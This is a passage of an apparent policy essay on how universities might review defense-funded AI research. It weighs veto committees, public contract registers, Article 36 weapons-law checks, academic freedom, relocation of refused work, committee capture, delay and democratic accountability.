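| Enforceability | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
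| Restraint | 0.15 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Harm with no ethics review (the default) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harm with full ethics review | 98.1 | 100 | 20 |

With the printed defaults, a veto prevents no harm. Those zeros are probably placeholders, but the more favorable result in the last column is no better as evidence, because harm falls by 80 only when someone enters 0.8. With the same input, the model would give the same result whatever the committee did. It has no variable for a committee that approves everything, misjudges a project or loses the work to another institution, so it can't show that vetoes work, only what would follow if they did.

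The better evidence comes from the precedents that Sahoo and colleagues discuss. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although forecasts had predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s, and Sahoo and colleagues credit the inspection regime with much of the difference. But nobody can account for copies of a neural network the way inspectors can account for uranium. Human-subjects boards are a closer precedent because they make binding decisions at universities before research begins. They show that professors can accept a veto, but the boards judge risks to a few identifiable people, which is much easier than judging what an army might do. Sahoo and colleagues list studies of real veto decisions as work still to be done.

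### Public registers of defense contracts

Campaigners, students and journalists have asked for information about universities' defense contracts in various forms. The simplest version is a public register that the university updates whenever it signs a defense contract. Each entry could include the title, sponsor, amount and dates, any limits on publication or staffing, and the reviews the project had passed. The register would not give anyone the power to stop a project.

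Universities would add each contract to a register when they signed it, so coverage would be excellent if the register included money that arrives through companies and other universities. The register would mainly help outsiders, who have had trouble getting this information in Bristol and Berlin. It would also make other reviews easier to check, because someone could compare its contracts with the cases an ethics committee had seen.

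Publishing a list of defense-funded projects would have modest drawbacks. Entries would appear only after an agreement was signed, so rivals could not use them to take ideas that had not yet been funded. For classified work, the university might be able to list only the sponsor and amount. The more serious danger is that campaigners would use the list to target individuals, a concern MIT's student newspaper raised in the case of Daniela Rus. Listing departments instead of professors would reduce this risk, but not in a department with only one robotics group.

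A register may also change decisions indirectly. An administrator who knows that a contract's title and sponsor will be public next month has a reason to ask about the contract now, but only if somebody reads the register.

### A weapons-law check

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, already requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Germany, Belgium, Japan and South Korea are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Defense Department reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules. A British campaign group named after the article coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2014, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note.

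The duty to review whether new weapons are lawful falls on states, but universities could adopt a similar review. Before signing a contract to develop a weapon or adapt a component for one, a university would have a specialist in the law of war consider whether the weapon was inherently indiscriminate, would cause unnecessary suffering or was banned by treaty. This would appeal to deans who believe that administrators should judge only whether research is lawful. Giving the specialist the power to reject contracts would pose little threat to academic freedom, since few professors would claim a right to develop an illegal weapon.

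The legal check would rarely stop a project, because most weapons are lawful, even though a lawful weapon can be used in a war crime. The result also depends on which treaties a country has joined, and South Korea, for example, has not joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions. The check would also cover only weapons. A general object detector is not a weapon, so the aerial-images project would probably never reach the lawyer.

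The check would be more useful for projects close to a finished system. A state's lawyers need to know whether a targeting system can distinguish soldiers from civilians in the conditions where an army will use it. A university group that built the recognition software would know its error rates best. The university could therefore insist on a contract that requires the group to test the software in those conditions and the ministry to pass the results to its legal reviewers. The reviewers would then be better informed, even if the university never learned their conclusion.

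### Academic freedom and relocation

Any review with power over a grant can interfere with academic freedom. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can still do the same work with other money. That is a good answer for a seed grant from one institute, but it weakens as other funders adopt the same review, a future that Bernstein and colleagues say they should prepare for. It would also be weaker for defense grants, because the military funds so much of the computing research at American universities that a professor might struggle to replace its money.

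Of the 16 Stanford researchers interviewed, 11 thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and five of those 11 wanted it to try revision first. Some engineers worried that the panel would start judging proposals on social benefit as well as scientific merit, or that fear of harm would keep people from studying dangerous subjects at all. In Germany, critics could also use the reasoning of the Bavarian ruling to argue against a binding veto.

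A university can reduce conflict with academic freedom by publishing narrow grounds for refusing funding and trying conditions before refusal. It can also review funding from sources it doesn't ban. A Stanford committee on fossil fuel funding recommended against a ban because of academic freedom but wanted stronger oversight of the programs through which companies provide money, according to the Coalition for a True School of Sustainability. The coalition, a campaign group, considered this far too weak.

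A different objection is that review may achieve little, because refused work can move to an affiliated laboratory, a company or another university. If a committee stopped 80 percent of harmful projects but three-quarters of the stopped projects continued elsewhere, the number of harmful projects would fall by only 20 percent. Sahoo and colleagues similarly argue that a university that holds back alone loses money to less careful competitors. They want funding agencies to require review everywhere, as federal agencies did with human-subjects boards.

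The Pentagon could quickly require universities to have a review committee, as its audit of foreign ties showed, but it has little reason to require one that could refuse its own grants. A civilian funder could impose the rule on universities that also take defense money, though it would risk a political fight. Without such a rule, research refused by one university could move to another. This is probably a strong objection to review for someone who wants to keep a technology out of a weapon. It matters less to someone who mainly cares about what the university itself does, or about whether its doctoral students have to work on targeting.

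### Expertise, capture and delay

Few professors know much about both neural networks and war. The Stanford panel drew on nine departments, including history and philosophy, and still received statements about laboratory safety that should have gone to a human-subjects board. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, has argued that ethics committees need to be equipped for all of AI's risks, many of which fall outside their usual scope. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a proposal for biology, recommends training for committee members and researchers, and a national panel that could advise on difficult cases.

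A national panel would suit military AI as well, because a university that sees one difficult contract a year can't keep a specialist on hand. Some questions don't need a specialist, such as whether a call for basic research mentions targeting. Estimating how much a new training method would improve a drone is much harder, and a committee that can't do it should say so in its decision instead of guessing.

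Either supporters or opponents of defense-funded research could capture a review committee. Harvard's committee on the Cambridge Project included people whose units were applying for the money. Politicians might also try to capture a committee with a veto to block research they disliked. Sahoo and colleagues reply that narrow triggers for review, mixed membership, appeals and public reasons would limit abuse. They add that the alternative is no governance, but openness rules, civil clauses and misuse committees already exist. Their safeguards are sensible, but the phrase "credible military integration" would make the triggers broad. It is also unclear who would choose the organizations that speak for affected communities, especially when the people at risk live in a country the weapon might be used against.

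Delay is the most manageable of these problems. The veto procedure would take up to 40 days, less than 4 percent of a three-year grant. This becomes a problem when it falls just before a deadline, which reviewers can avoid by sorting cases first. In the European Union's Horizon 2020 program, staff or outside experts checked every proposal in line for funding, and only serious or complex cases got a full assessment, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a first check by staff or junior researchers could halve the faculty panel's work.

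Sahoo and colleagues propose a deadline after which projects are approved automatically. This protects researchers from a slow committee, but it also lets projects through without a decision when the committee is overworked. Listing these approvals separately in a public register would at least show how often this happens.

### Leaving defense to elected governments

The objection that elected governments should decide what armies need applies as much to a committee with a veto as to university administrators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that developing autonomous weapons for deterrence might become necessary if an aggressive power built autonomous forces that nothing else could counter. A committee that had refused the research for years would then look reckless.

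If one university refuses a project, the government can still have the work done elsewhere. Even when an elected government has the authority to fund a weapon, a university may decline to help build it, just as a company may decline a defense contract. Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *When Intent Isn’t Enough* that responsibility for dual-use research is spread across the whole research system. On that view, a government's approval does not relieve the university of its share.

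The reply is weaker for public universities, which a legislature funds and can regulate. It is also weaker if the country is at war and has few other places to do the research, or if many universities refuse together, because the government might then have no alternative. Sahoo and colleagues try to answer the democratic objection with elected members, public meetings and fixed terms. These measures would make a committee accountable to the campus, but not to the country's voters. A committee that refused only research on illegal weapons would be much easier to defend, since it would be applying law that the government had already accepted.

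The objection hardly applies to the milder proposals, since Stanford's panel gives advice and a register would only make information available. People who believe that voters should control defense policy have good reason to support a register, because voters need to be able to look up the contracts to judge how their government uses universities.
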